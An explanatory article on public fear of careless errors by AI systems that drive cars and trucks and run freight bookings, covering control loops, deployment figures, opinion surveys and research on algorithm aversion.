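# Public fear of careless errors by AI systems that control logistics and safety-critical operations

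## What it means to put an AI system in control

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now drive taxis and freight trucks on public roads, and they book, route and pay for shipments. Many people fear that a system with this authority will make a careless error, one that a sensible person would have avoided. The fear is about ordinary operation, when nobody has attacked the system or given it a harmful order. How serious such an error can be depends on what the system controls and whether anyone can stop it.

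A driverless car runs what engineers call a control loop, a repeated cycle of sensing, choosing, acting and sensing the result. For example, the car might come up behind a row of cones closing off the right-hand lane, where a crew is digging. Cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) send data to the car's computer, which identifies the cones, the workers, the kerb and the traffic in the left lane. The software predicts where each moving object will be over the next few seconds, chooses to slow down, signal and merge left, and sends commands to the brakes and steering. After the car moves a metre or so, the sensors measure the new scene and the computation starts again.

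Many errors do little harm because the loop repeats so quickly. If the software mistakes a cone for a litter bin in one camera image, it receives another image a fraction of a second later, when the car has hardly moved. An error that repeats on every pass is much more dangerous. If the software labels every cone correctly but does not recognise that a slanting row of cones marks a closed lane, more images will not help. The car may stop and block the street, or it may steer through a gap towards the trench. Driverless cars have misread closed lanes on real streets.

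*Artificial Intelligence for Safety-Critical Systems in Industrial and Transportation Domains*, a survey of the engineering literature by Perez-Cerrolaza, Abella and colleagues, reports that engineers aim for about one dangerous failure in a billion hours of operation for the most critical equipment, or one in roughly 114,000 years. In most other uses of AI, a model that is right 99% of the time counts as excellent. At ten readings a second, that model would make 360 wrong readings an hour. Most wrong readings do no harm, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but the gap is so large that designers do not rely on the model's accuracy alone. They restrict where a self-driving car may drive, and they may add a runtime monitor, a simpler component that can override the main controller.

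### Rules, learned models and agents

People use "AI" for several kinds of controller, and these go wrong in different ways.

Some controllers follow fixed rules that an engineer writes in advance. The survey's example is a rule to stop at every stop sign. Rules suit settings where the designers can list the possible situations, such as railway interlocking, the equipment that keeps signallers from setting two trains on conflicting routes. An inspector can read and check the rules, but they fail in situations the engineer did not foresee.

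Other controllers learn from many examples, such as street images in which people have labelled the cones. A training procedure adjusts a neural network until its outputs match the labels, and nobody writes a definition of a cone. As Perez-Cerrolaza and colleagues explain, machine learning starts from data rather than from the specification used in traditional safety engineering, so the examples have to supply the rules and constraints. An unusual arrangement of cones that hardly appears in the examples may produce a bad output, and engineers won't find the reason in any line of code. A driverless car usually combines the two approaches, with learned perception, partly learned planning, and written rules around both.

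An AI agent is a system that uses software tools to carry out tasks and is built on a language model, the kind of software behind chatbots. It works from messages and database records, whereas a self-driving car works from camera images, and it can make bookings, send replies and issue payments. C.H. Robinson, a large American freight company, has tools that read a customer's email, classify the request and reply with a price. According to Modern Retail's *The reality of AI supply chain hype*, this lets the company book about 3,000 appointments a day. Johnson (2025) found agents appearing in virtually every software platform that shippers deal with, for work such as demand planning and auditing freight bills, although most logistics professionals had not yet noticed a change in how they worked.

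An agent also runs a control loop, but the feedback is often slow. A car's sensors register the effect of a steering command almost immediately, but if an agent enters the wrong delivery date, the first sign of the mistake may be a truck arriving at a locked gate three days later. By then the agent may have made a hundred other bookings based on the same misreading.

### Who acts, and who can intervene

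The same software can be given very different amounts of authority. It can advise, suggesting a route or a price while a person decides whether to use it. It can act under supervision, doing the work while a person watches or approves. In driver assistance, for example, the automation steers and brakes, but a human driver must keep watching and remains responsible. It can also act alone, as in driverless operation, where the designers expect no human driver to intervene.

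Companies often mix these arrangements. David Vallejo, who heads the digital supply chain business at the software company SAP, told the trade publication TechTarget that businesses still want a person involved when decisions span several companies and affect promises to customers, though more to approve the decisions than to do hands-on work. Many lower-stakes decisions can run "lights out", with nobody involved. Vallejo, whose company sells this technology, also thought it was probably more mature than customers' trust in it.

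Giving an AI system control changes how engineers classify it as well as who takes the blame. Perez-Cerrolaza and colleagues point out that some AI technology cannot meet the safety standards, even with extra safeguards. Engineers may still use it for driver assistance, which they do not classify as safety-critical because the driver is responsible for watching it and taking over. Without a driver, the same software needs a different justification.

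Under ISO 22989, the international standard on AI terminology, a system is autonomous only if it can change its own operating domain or goals without outside control. The robotaxis and driverless trucks of 2026 do not meet that definition, since their operators decide where they may go. Companies use the word "autonomous" far more loosely, usually to mean that no person took part in a particular task.

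### What "careless" can mean for a machine

People are careless when they let their attention wander, but a control system has no attention to lose. It does not get tired or bored towards the end of a shift, and a trained neural network can give the same output every time it receives the same input. The word "careless" can therefore only describe how a machine's error looks to people, not its cause. They see that the information was available and that a competent person would have used it, but the system acted anyway.

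The psychologist James Reason's distinction between slips and mistakes, in *Human Error* (1990), helps to classify errors by AI systems. A slip is a failure to carry out a sound plan, as when someone making tea pours the milk into the sugar bowl. A mistake is a flaw in the plan itself, which is carried out as intended. Reason was writing about people, whose actions can be compared with their own intentions. A machine's actions have to be compared with what its designers and operators wanted from it.

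When applied to AI systems, what Reason calls a slip becomes a routine slip, in which the system performs a familiar action wrongly or when it should not have performed it at all. An agent that books the same collection twice has made a routine slip. What Reason calls a mistake becomes a judgement error, in which the system chooses the wrong action because it misread the situation or missed the purpose of a rule. Examples include a car that treats a closed lane as an open lane with some cones in it, and an agent that follows an instruction to pick the cheapest carrier and puts vaccines on a truck without refrigeration. The distinction is not always clear. A double booking may result from a misread email, in which case the visible slip began as a judgement error.

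Older safety standards deal mainly with failures of electronics and software, such as corrupted memory or a programming fault. Perez-Cerrolaza and colleagues describe how driver assistance forced engineers to add another category, in which every component works as built but the system still fails, for instance because it meets conditions missing from its training. The car industry wrote a separate standard for this problem, called "safety of the intended functionality". Most of what the public would call a careless error by a machine falls into this category.

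Careless errors by AI systems differ from misuse and sabotage, in which a person sets out to cause harm, and from unauthorised action, in which an AI agent goes beyond what its operators have allowed.

### Why freight belongs beside cars and control rooms

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill or injure people or cause serious damage. Most freight software does not meet that definition. Brad Forester, a consultant to manufacturers and logistics companies, told TechTarget that the risks when it fails are late deliveries, empty shelves and contractual penalties.

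Some freight errors can harm people. Logistics systems direct trucks, forklifts and cranes. They also decide how medicines travel, and a drug spoiled by a night in a hot warehouse may look normal to the patient who takes it. Dangerous goods, the transport industry's term for cargo such as fuels, corrosive chemicals and lithium batteries, need correct paperwork because ship's officers and firefighters act on it. The risk therefore depends more on the shipment than on the software, since the same booking software may arrange a load of garden chairs and then a load of oxygen cylinders.

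Some firms restrict their systems for this reason. Mercury ships temperature-controlled medical devices, diagnostic kits and biological samples. Its chief executive, Josh Medow, told TechTarget that the company had made its AI more reliable by limiting what the AI may do. He did not expect to let it work alone on problems such as a delayed flight from Boston to London, where someone has to look for another carrier, weigh the customer's options, and tell the customs broker and the recipient.

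Engineers formalize this restriction as the operational design domain, the stated conditions, such as roads, weather, speeds and tasks, in which a system is designed to work. Aurora, an American developer of driverless trucks, has expanded its domain in stages. Its first commercial software release covered daytime driving between Dallas and Houston, according to Jacobs, in *Driverless freight hits a new milestone with Aurora's 1,000-mile route*. Later releases added night driving and a route west to El Paso, and then a 15-hour run from Fort Worth to Phoenix. The robotaxi company Waymo also works inside mapped boundaries, to which it added nearly 250 square miles in October 2026, according to Lambert (2026), in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*.

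Office software also has limits, though they are harder to define. Chris Burchett of the supply chain software company Blue Yonder told TechTarget that companies can reliably automate highly structured work, such as planning how to load and route trucks, but that agents are limited when conditions differ from those their makers prepared them for.

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, either by luck or because someone caught it in time. For example, a driverless car might enter a coned-off lane and stop a metre short of a trench, or a pharmacy assistant might notice that a delivery is warm and throw it away. Near misses matter because they are far more common than injuries and often have the same causes, but they are easy to leave unrecorded.

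### How much control people had handed over by late 2026

The freight company C.H. Robinson says that its AI autonomously handles 92% of its fourth-party logistics shipments, by truck, ship, plane and train, from creating the order to paying the carrier. A fourth-party logistics provider manages a customer's whole logistics network, including the third-party providers that move or store the goods.

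The 92% figure covers shipments for C.H. Robinson's own fourth-party customers, as Supply & Demand Chain Executive's *C.H. Robinson's AI Technology to Autonomously Handle 4PL Shipments* explains. These are only part of the roughly 37 million shipments the company manages each year across all its services. Computer Weekly's *Tracking AI in the supply chain* gives the figure as a share of fourth-party shipments "globally", which could suggest the entire industry. The company supplied the figure, which does not show how often employees stepped in. C.H. Robinson says that its agents rely on the expertise of its human logisticians.

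The consulting firm Kearney's 2026 report on the state of logistics, as quoted by Modern Retail, concludes that an autonomous, AI-powered supply chain "remains aspirational". Kearney's *2026 state of logistics key takeaways* (2026) divides the work of AI into interpreting, predicting, recommending and executing, and rates the first two as the most mature. Only executing puts a system in control. A survey by the research firm Gartner found that 17% of supply chain organisations were redesigning their processes around AI straight away, while about 83% were introducing it step by step.

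The two positions are compatible, because one company can automate most of a well-defined stream of transactions for customers whose data it already holds while the wider industry is still organizing its spreadsheets. Kearney's own lead author, Korhan Acar, said in *Disruption a permanent feature of global supply chain* that AI and autonomous trucking were moving rapidly from pilots to large-scale use. This evidence suggests that AI agents already do a great deal of routine freight work, but the 92% figure is a poor guide to how much of the industry runs without people.

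Waymo, a driverless taxi service owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, was open to the public in 14 American cities by September 2026, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). State data in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) show 1,528,823 driverless rides in California that month.

Driverless trucks are at a much earlier stage. Aurora reported more than 500,000 driverless miles by October, according to Financial Express' *Driverless 18-wheelers are hitting US roads. Are they ready for every emergency?* Land Line's *Aurora ramping up its driverless truck production* reports that the company expected to have 200 driverless trucks at work by the end of the year. Aurora launched a fleet without an observer on board only in July, and FreightWaves' *Aurora races toward scale with new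 driverless hardware* notes that the truck makers PACCAR and Volvo had not yet fully approved running without one.

Full automation is ordinary on rails, at least in cities. RATP Dev's *Unlocking the Full Potential of Automated Metro* puts the world's fully automated metro lines at more than 2,300 km. RATP Dev operates metros and has an interest in promoting them, but Trackopedia's *Automated metro lines could double in length by 2030* reports an earlier count by the public transport association UITP and the consultancy Roland Berger, which found 1,686 km in 2023, or 9% of all metro track. These trains mostly follow fixed signalling rules on track that nobody else uses, so their record is little guide to how a machine-learning system would handle a street.

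Shipping has handed the least control to AI systems. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, brought in a voluntary safety code for autonomous cargo ships on 1 July 2026 and plans a binding one for 2032. IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026) describes the number of crewless and remotely operated ships as limited. Under the code, a human master keeps overall responsibility for the ship, even when working from an office on shore.

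## What surveys show people are afraid of

Most Americans say they would be uncomfortable riding in a driverless car. The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 American adults between 17 and 23 February 2026, and 71% said they would be "not too" or "not at all" comfortable (Bishop, 2026, *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car*). Another 16% said they would be somewhat comfortable, and 7% said they would be extremely or very comfortable.

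Pew Research Center (2026) asked, "How comfortable would you be riding in a driverless car?" An earlier question had explained that such a car drives itself, so people were unlikely to be thinking of driver assistance. Pew recruits its panel at random from postal addresses and gives a margin of error of 1.6 percentage points, so its figures deserve more weight than those from polls of volunteers. But Pew did not ask people why they would be uncomfortable. Some may imagine the car running a red light, while others may simply dislike the idea of an empty driver's seat.

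### Discomfort, distrust and fear

Other pollsters have asked about trust, willingness, concern or fear, and the answers measure different things, though they are easy to confuse. Discomfort is a guess about how a ride would feel, distrust is a belief that the car might not drive safely, and fear is an emotion about getting hurt. A nervous flyer may trust the aircraft completely and still be frightened, and someone who distrusts driverless cars may feel no fear because they never plan to get into one.

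Discomfort can also have little to do with the machine. *America meets the self-driving car*, by Batur and Pendyala, describes a survey of 8,567 American adults in February and March 2026. About 25% said they would feel comfortable riding alone in a self-driving car, but only 16% would feel comfortable sharing one with strangers. The software drives the same way either way, so the extra discomfort comes from the other passengers.

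In a 2025 poll of 1,002 American adults by the polling company YouGov, 74% expressed little or no trust in driverless taxis. In a survey of drivers the same year by AAA, the American Automobile Association, 61% said they were afraid of fully self-driving vehicles, 26% were unsure and 13% would trust one, according to the radio station KQAK. AAA's 61% can't be compared directly with the 71% who were uncomfortable in Pew's survey, because AAA surveyed only drivers, a year earlier, and far more of them were unsure than the 5% in Pew's survey.

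Surveys get their highest figures when they ask whether people are "concerned". Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *New Polling Data Shows Overwhelming Support for Safeguards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that 81% of respondents were concerned about sharing the road with driverless cars. *Society Won't Accept Driverless Cars Without A Serious Safety Net* reports that the polling firm Big Village interviewed 2,023 adults online from 4 to 8 March. Advocates, a campaign group that wants federal safety standards for these vehicles, published the poll while Congress was debating a transport bill, and its president called the results "a clear mandate to act". The group's advocacy does not make the figure wrong, but "concerned" can mean anything from mild unease to dread. The question was also about sharing the road, which affects people who would never book a robotaxi. WardsAuto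 reported that the group's 2023 poll also found more than four in five adults concerned.

The share of people giving the strongest answer varies much less with the wording. In Pew's survey, 43% of Americans chose "not at all comfortable". In the Advocates poll, 42% were "very concerned", and 40% told YouGov they would not trust a driverless taxi at all. About two in five Americans seem to firmly reject the technology however the question is worded, while the wording seems to mostly affect the answers of people with milder views. Nobody has checked whether the same kinds of people give the strongest answer each time.

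Views also differ between countries. YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars* covers buses, trains and metros as well as cars. Auto Express' *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars* gives the answers on riding in a self-driving car. The table combines these answers into two groups, and the remaining people answered "don't know".

| Country | Very or fairly comfortable | Very or fairly uncomfortable |
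| --- | --- | --- |
| Singapore | 43% | 44% |
| Poland | 39% | 41% |
| United States | 31% | 63% |
| Spain | 30% | 61% |
| Italy | 28% | 61% |
| France | 26% | 64% |
| Germany | 26% | 65% |
| Britain | 20% | 73% |

Singaporeans were almost evenly divided, although 62% expected driverless cars to become more skilful than human drivers one day. Some people who expect this are therefore still reluctant to ride in one now. Ipsos (2026), a polling company, asked people in 31 countries whether they would feel safe in a self-driving vehicle, and on average 36% said safe and 36% unsafe. People in Asia-Pacific and Latin America were more likely to say they would feel safe, so the American and British figures are a poor guide to opinion worldwide.

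British surveys are also hard to compare over time. YouGov's *Driverless cars may be the transport of the future* reports that in 2016, 53% of Britons said they would be afraid to ride in a self-driving car. In January 2026, YouGov (2026) asked 5,168 British adults how willing they would be "to be a passenger in a fully driverless car", and 68% were unwilling. People may have become more wary over the decade, or they may find it easier to say they are unwilling than afraid.

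### Why riders are more comfortable than non-riders

People who have ridden in a driverless car are much more comfortable with the idea than people who have not. In Pew's survey, 40% of riders would be extremely or very comfortable, compared with 5% of non-riders. Batur and Pendyala found that 72% of riders and 21% of non-riders were at least somewhat comfortable riding alone.

Lower fear among people who have ridden in driverless cars does not show that a ride removes the fear, because riders choose to ride. The most frightened people will not book a driverless car, so they stay in the non-rider group. A ride might still have helped them, and Matthew Conde, a spokesman for AAA in Idaho, said that some fears "may quickly subside" as people gain experience of the technology.

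Selection alone could produce a gap as large as Pew's. On Pew's figures, about 7 in every 100 adults are extremely or very comfortable, and about 2 of those 7 have ridden, compared with about 3 of the other 93. If riding had never changed anyone's mind, comfortable people would have to be about nine times as likely as everyone else to have taken a ride. Batur and Pendyala found a difference just as big between age groups, with 12.8% of people aged 25 to 44 having ridden, compared with 1.1% of those aged 65 or over. Riders are also richer, better educated and more often male than average, and all of these groups report more comfort with the technology in general.

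Riding in an autonomous vehicle probably reassures some people. Marketplace's *Americans are warming up to the idea of autonomous vehicles, survey finds* (2026) reports on a survey by Cox Automotive, a company that serves the car trade, in which 83% of riders said their view of autonomous vehicles had improved after a ride. This is better evidence of a change than Pew's gap, because Cox asked riders directly whether their view had changed. But the result depends on riders' memory of what they used to think, and it covers only people who were willing to get in. To measure the effect properly, researchers would have to offer rides by lottery, including to nervous people, and then compare the views of winners and losers.

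Cox also seems to have surveyed an unusual group of people. According to Scripps News' *More Americans are open to robotaxis, but many still have concerns*, 18% of the Americans Cox surveyed had used a robotaxi. The figure was 5% in Pew's February survey, 7% in Batur and Pendyala's, and about 10% in a survey the Miami Herald (2026) reported in April. Robotaxi services grew during the year, but probably not enough to explain such a wide range. An online panel with many early adopters could overstate how favorably Americans view the technology.

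In a survey by Batur and Pendyala's team, three in four Americans said they wanted to be able to take over manually if something went wrong. Riders were no less likely to say so than non-riders, so experience does not seem to affect the wish for control.

### How fear moved after publicised crashes

AAA's surveys of American drivers about their fear of self-driving cars span several well-known accidents. In 2016, 75% said they were afraid, according to Automotive Fleet's *75% of U.S. Drivers Fear Self-Driving Cars* (2016). The share was 78% a year later, according to Gajanan (2017), in *Majority of Americans Fear Riding in Self-Driving Cars, Poll Finds*. It then dropped to 63% but was back up to 73% by May 2018, as Insurance Journal's *American Drivers Grow More Afraid of Driverless Vehicles* (2018) reported. Two months earlier, an Uber test car had hit and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona.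 The share was still 71% in 2019, and *Who's Afraid of Self-Driving Cars?*, on Cars.com, reports that AAA attributed the fear partly to recent high-profile accidents.

The later figures fit this explanation less well. Telematics Wire's *Most Americans remain skeptical of autonomous vehicles* puts the share of frightened drivers at 55% in 2022, 68% in 2023 and 66% in 2024. The sharp rise came before the best-known robotaxi accident of those years, in October 2023, when a car operated by Cruise dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. The share was slightly lower in the next survey. Less famous incidents may have influenced people in 2022, but a yearly survey cannot separate the effect of a crash from that of other news.

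By 2025 the share who were afraid had fallen to about six in ten, and Puma's *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists* reports that the share who would trust a self-driving vehicle had risen from 9% to 13% in a year. Attitudes seem to have warmed since then. YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2025) found that 25% of Americans were very or somewhat enthusiastic about the development of driverless cars in September 2025, and its *Driverless Cars* (2026) found that 32% were in May 2026. However, people who are enthusiastic about the technology's future may still be afraid to ride in a driverless car today.

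### What people expect to go wrong

A few surveys ask for reasons. YouGov polled 1,053 Londoners between 12 and 19 June 2026 for the London Assembly, an elected body that was looking into plans for driverless taxis. The Assembly's *YouGov survey finds opposition to the introduction of autonomous passenger vehicles* reports that the most common concern, chosen by 48%, was the vehicles' ability to respond to unexpected situations such as emergencies. Another 41% chose road danger, and 39% chose system or technical failure.

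The most common answer is also the closest to a fear of careless errors, such as a car in working order driving past a police officer who is waving traffic back from a fire. More Londoners chose it than chose breakdowns. The difference is modest, though, and respondents could evidently pick more than one answer, so many of them probably worry about both.

The insurer Allianz got similar answers in a 2025 survey of several European countries. Business Motoring's *UK is most concerned in Europe about self-driving cars* reports that 74% of British respondents worried that the cars might not be safe in unpredictable situations, and 73% worried about their reliability. In other countries, 67% to 71% worried about unpredictable situations and around 65% about reliability. Bad weather is an everyday example of an unpredictable situation. In YouGov's American poll on driverless taxis, 29% of people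 would be comfortable only in good weather, and another 11% in any conditions.

People are much more relaxed about automation when a person stays in charge. Gajanan reports that in a 2017 AAA survey, 78% of Americans were afraid of riding in a car that drives itself, yet 59% wanted autonomous technology in their next car. The 59% apparently wanted help with braking or parking while they stayed in control. Similarly, 61% of European respondents to a 2025 survey by the Chinese carmaker XPeng named loss of human control as a leading fear of AI, according to Auto Express' *Only 13% of Europeans would get in a self-driving car, survey finds*. XPeng sells cars with driver assistance, and some of its figures are hard to reconcile. It reports that 13% of Europeans would ride in a self-driving car, but gives 34% for Britain and 63% for Spain.

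Losing control is also a broader worry than careless error, because an attacker could take control too. GB News' *Motorists back away from self-driving cars as 'very negative' views cause havoc* describes a British survey that separated fear of hacking from fear of losing human control by asking for people's main concern. The article lists lack of human control first, followed by hacking and cybersecurity at 12%, insurance and liability at 11%, ethical dilemmas in emergencies at 10% and cost at 8%. Few people put hacking first, but it worries many, since 62% of Allianz's British respondents, who could express several worries, mentioned privacy and data security.

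Job losses are a separate concern from safety. Researchers at the University of California San Diego analysed answers from 4,631 members of Pew's panel, and around 85% believed driverless cars would lead to job losses (KPBS, 2026). In Britain, more than 60% of people expect a negative effect on jobs, and 73% would be uncomfortable in a driverless car. Auto Express says that British people fear job losses more than danger, but its figures do not support this ranking, because people were predicting an effect on the economy rather than choosing their biggest worry.

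The fear of losing work to AI and the fear of its careless errors rest on opposite assumptions. A taxi driver loses work to a driverless car only if the car drives well enough to keep its customers, whereas someone who expects careless errors assumes it will drive badly at least some of the time. Many people hold both views, which is consistent if they think companies will replace drivers before the technology is good enough.

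A minority has the reverse complaint about the driving. In the Cox survey, 27% thought a robotaxi might be too cautious and hesitant.

### Trucks, ships and trains

Public polls rarely cover freight, and the few questions about it concern trucks. In the Advocates poll, 85% of respondents were concerned about driverless tractor-trailers and delivery trucks, compared with 81% for cars. The gap was wider among those who were "very concerned", at 54% for trucks and 42% for cars. A likely reason is that a loaded truck's weight would make a mistake at motorway speed more damaging, but Advocates did not report respondents' reasons.

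People who work with automated systems can describe their worries in more detail. Asbjørn Lein Aalberg and Trond Kongsvik of the Norwegian University of Science and Technology studied written comments from 1,009 captains and mates on Norwegian ships, who were among 2,016 respondents to a survey about automation. They sorted the comments into 12 categories of concerns and needs using a topic model, a statistical method that finds words that tend to occur together. *Here's why seafarers have little confidence in autonomous ships* (Norwegian SciTech News, 2026) lists all 12 with examples.

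Several categories concern mistakes by the machine. The officers doubted the reliability of the automation and wanted to know how a ship would handle emergencies and rough conditions. One did not want to meet an autonomous ship in waves of more than four metres if it failed to take the "bad weather route" that human crews take. This would be an error of judgement, in which the ship follows a permitted course that an experienced sailor would have avoided. Another officer shared the Londoners' main worry, writing that "completely unforeseen events cannot be replaced by a matrix".

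Other categories are about what happens when nobody is there to help. The officers asked for backup systems, manual override, a continued human presence and enough crew. They pointed out that people on board also maintain the equipment and evacuate passengers, which a navigation system cannot do. They also wanted easy-to-use equipment, proper training, and a long trial period with staff on board.

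Aalberg was surprised that many officers worried most about themselves. They expected to lose their skills and become mentally lazy if they only watched a screen. One complained that crews were already less alert because they expected an alarm for everything. These officers feared that automation would make human mistakes more likely.

The study provides valuable detail, but it does not show what share of officers are afraid. Only about half of the surveyed officers wrote a comment, and a comment about backup systems may come from someone who is happy with automation. Officers also have a personal stake, so a captain who writes "do not reduce staffing" may be thinking about an evacuation or about their job, and probably both. In the wider research, officers generally trusted the automation they already had on board, which they treated as an extra tool, but had doubts about ships that would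 sail without them.

Only 31% of British respondents to an older survey by the law firm Kennedys were comfortable with the idea of autonomous trains, which ought to be the easiest case because automated lines have run for decades. London Underground's Victoria line has used the technology since the 1960s, but passengers may not know this. The line still has a member of staff in the cab, so millions of people have used automatic driving without having to consider whether they would accept a train with no staff on board.

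### Letting AI make the final decision

Rutgers University has come closest to asking a general question about putting AI in charge. It surveyed 5,154 American adults online between 5 July and 1 August 2026. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that fewer than one in ten would let AI decide by itself who gets a job, a loan, a college place, parole or priority for medical treatment. More would let AI assist, with 34% accepting this for hiring and 26% for parole. Between 45% and 54% did not want AI used in these decisions at all.

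The Rutgers team also found that familiarity with AI made little difference to how worried people were. Half of all respondents said they were worried about AI, and so did 48% of those who used it every day. The researchers adjusted their sample to match the population, but it came from people who sign up for online surveys, so the exact percentages are less certain than Pew's.

These answers cannot simply be applied to machinery, because all five decisions are about how an institution treats a person. Someone may object to a computer refusing parole because they think a prisoner deserves to be heard by a human being, even if the computer never makes a mistake. That objection does not apply to moving a shipping container. The same person might be happy for AI to run a crane, or might be more worried because the crane can kill someone. Pollsters have rarely asked about cranes, warehouses,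 ports or power grids. Most people never see the control systems in such places and would have little experience to base an answer on.

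## How people judge errors made by machines

People often judge a machine's error more harshly than the same error by a person. Psychologists have studied this in experiments on forecasts, government services and car crashes, and their results help explain the discomfort people report in surveys. But people sometimes prefer a machine's advice to a person's, and they blame the driver more when a driver and an automated car both make a mistake.

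### Losing confidence in an algorithm

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject an algorithm after seeing it err, even when it errs less than a person. An algorithm here is any formula or rule for making a forecast. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey tested the idea in five studies, reported in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). In one, 361 people acted as business school admissions officers and predicted how real students had ranked in their class, using details such as test scores and work experience. A statistical model made predictions from the same details.

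One group of participants first saw 15 of the model's predictions alongside the true results. A second group made 15 predictions and saw how they had done, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. Everyone then chose whether their cash bonus would depend on the model's predictions or their own for ten more students.

Among participants who saw both sets of results, the model's predictions were off by 23 percentiles on average and their own by 27. Seeing the model's results still made people less likely to bet on it, while seeing their own did not significantly reduce their willingness to bet on themselves. This cost them money, since the model's predictions would have earned an average of $1.78 and their own $1.38.

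People were also less likely to choose the model after seeing it perform when the task was to rank American states by their number of airline passengers, even though people made nearly twice as much error as the model. The same happened when participants chose between the model and a stranger. Across the five studies, 83% of the people who saw both the model's and the human's results saw the model do better. Even they were less likely to choose it than people who had never seen it perform, although in one study this difference could have been due to chance.

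The effect was sometimes modest. In the largest study, some participants thought the model was more likely than they were to be exactly right. Among them, 63% of those who had not seen the model's results bet on it, compared with 55% of those who had.

Part of the disappointment came from unrealistic expectations. Before seeing any results, participants expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it managed only 6. Those who had seen it perform lowered their estimate to about 15, a sensible correction toward the true figure. People also lowered their estimate for themselves, from about 17 states to about 9, when the true figure was 2. Both estimates therefore fell by about half. Confidence ratings changed less evenly. Seeing errors lowered confidence in the model in all four studies that tested this, but lowered confidence in the human in only one. The costly mistake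 was that people then bet on the less accurate forecaster.

Dietvorst and colleagues also asked participants to compare the model's abilities with a person's. Participants thought the model was better at avoiding obvious mistakes, which does not fit the fear of careless machines very well. They thought people were better at learning from mistakes and, in the admissions task, at spotting exceptions. This is closer to Londoners' worry about how driverless taxis would respond to unexpected situations.

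People are much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm when they can slightly adjust its output. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey told 288 participants that a model for predicting school test results was wrong by 17.5 percentiles on average. When participants had to accept the model's predictions unchanged, 32% chose to use it, compared with 76% when they could adjust each prediction by up to 10 percentiles.

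The size of the allowed adjustment hardly mattered. In a second study of 816 people, 47% chose the model when they could not adjust its predictions, 71% when they could adjust them by up to 10 percentiles, and 68% when they could adjust them by up to 2. Those allowed 10 percentiles used about half of that. People seem to have wanted some influence over the result, but not necessarily much. Those who could make adjustments predicted more accurately because more of them used the model.

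This finding applies more easily to freight planning than to driving. A planner can move a delivery by an hour without doing much harm, but a nervous passenger who grabs the wheel in traffic could cause a crash. The finding may help explain why three in four Americans surveyed by Batur and Pendyala's team said they wanted to be able to take over from a self-driving car, even though most would presumably seldom do so.

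### When people prefer the algorithm

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that people often trust an algorithm's advice more than other people's. They asked 202 participants to guess a person's weight from a photograph, gave them all the same advice (163 pounds, one pound below the true weight), and let them guess again. Some participants read that the advice came from an algorithm, and others that it came from people in an earlier experiment. Both descriptions were true because the advice was the average of 415 earlier guesses.

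The researchers measured how far each person moved towards the advice:

weight on advice = (final guess − first guess) ÷ (advice − first guess)

The score runs from 0 for ignoring the advice to 1 for adopting it completely. The average was 0.45 for advice from the algorithm and 0.30 for advice from people. At those averages, a participant who first guessed 150 pounds would move to about 156 after the algorithm's advice and about 154 after other people's.

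People also preferred the algorithm's advice when predicting which songs would be popular and whom someone would find attractive. Other researchers whom Logg and colleagues asked to predict the result of the attraction experiment expected the opposite. The preference weakened when participants chose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Professional forecasters relied on the algorithm less than ordinary people did, which made their forecasts less accurate.

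These results are compatible with algorithm aversion. The people guessing weights did not find out whether the algorithm was right before they revised their guesses, and most of Dietvorst's participants also chose the model if they had not seen its results. People seem to begin with a good opinion of algorithms and lose it when they see errors. However, errors do not always have this effect. Logg and colleagues cite an experiment in which people still preferred a computer's arguments after seeing it make mistakes.

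The way most people learn about driverless cars encourages aversion to them. Dietvorst's participants saw all of the model's predictions, good and bad, while people who follow the news hear about the car that blocked a fire engine but not the thousands of trips that went normally.

*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), by Jackson Lu of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and seven co-authors, combined 442 results from 163 studies to work out when people prefer AI. The authors proposed that people prefer it when they think it is more capable than a human and the task does not need to be tailored to an individual. When both conditions held, people preferred AI by 0.27 standard deviations, a small effect. In other cases they preferred humans by 0.50, a medium effect. According to MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025), people tend to favor AI for detecting fraud but resist it in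 therapy and job interviews.

Driving needs little tailoring to the passenger, so under this theory people's attitudes toward a self-driving car depend mainly on whether they think it drives better than a person. People who expect careless errors think it does not. But the theory predicts individual cases only loosely. The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* shows that results varied widely, and that a new study could find a slight preference for humans even when people think the AI is more capable and the task needs little tailoring.

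Another review, *Not all AI is created equal* (2025), covered 440 results from 76,142 people and found a small average preference for humans (0.21 standard deviations). Responses were more negative in transportation and public safety than in business, but the overall preference had almost disappeared in the most recent years. The review also found that robots got the worst reception of all, whereas Lu's team found more appreciation for robots than for software. It is unclear which finding applies to driverless trucks, which are in effect large robots.

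Much of this research also has little to do with vehicles. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 works on public attitudes to AI, and only 10 were about autonomous vehicles.

### Dread and unfamiliarity

In *Perception of Risk* (1987), the psychologist Paul Slovic explained why people fear some hazards much more than the number of deaths would suggest. He and his colleagues asked people to rate 81 hazards, from bicycles to nuclear weapons, on 18 characteristics, such as how new the risk was. Many of the ratings rose and fell together, so the researchers could reduce them to two main dimensions.

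Dread is high when people feel they have no control over a hazard, when it could kill many people at once, and when it endangers some people but benefits others. Unfamiliarity, which Slovic called "unknown risk", is high when a hazard is new, when people cannot observe it, when scientists know little about it, or when its harm appears only later.

Dread had the stronger influence on what people wanted done. The more they dreaded a hazard, the more they wanted governments to regulate it. Experts' rankings of risk followed the number of deaths more closely than the public's did. When groups ranked 30 activities and technologies by risk, American students put nuclear power first and experts put it 20th.

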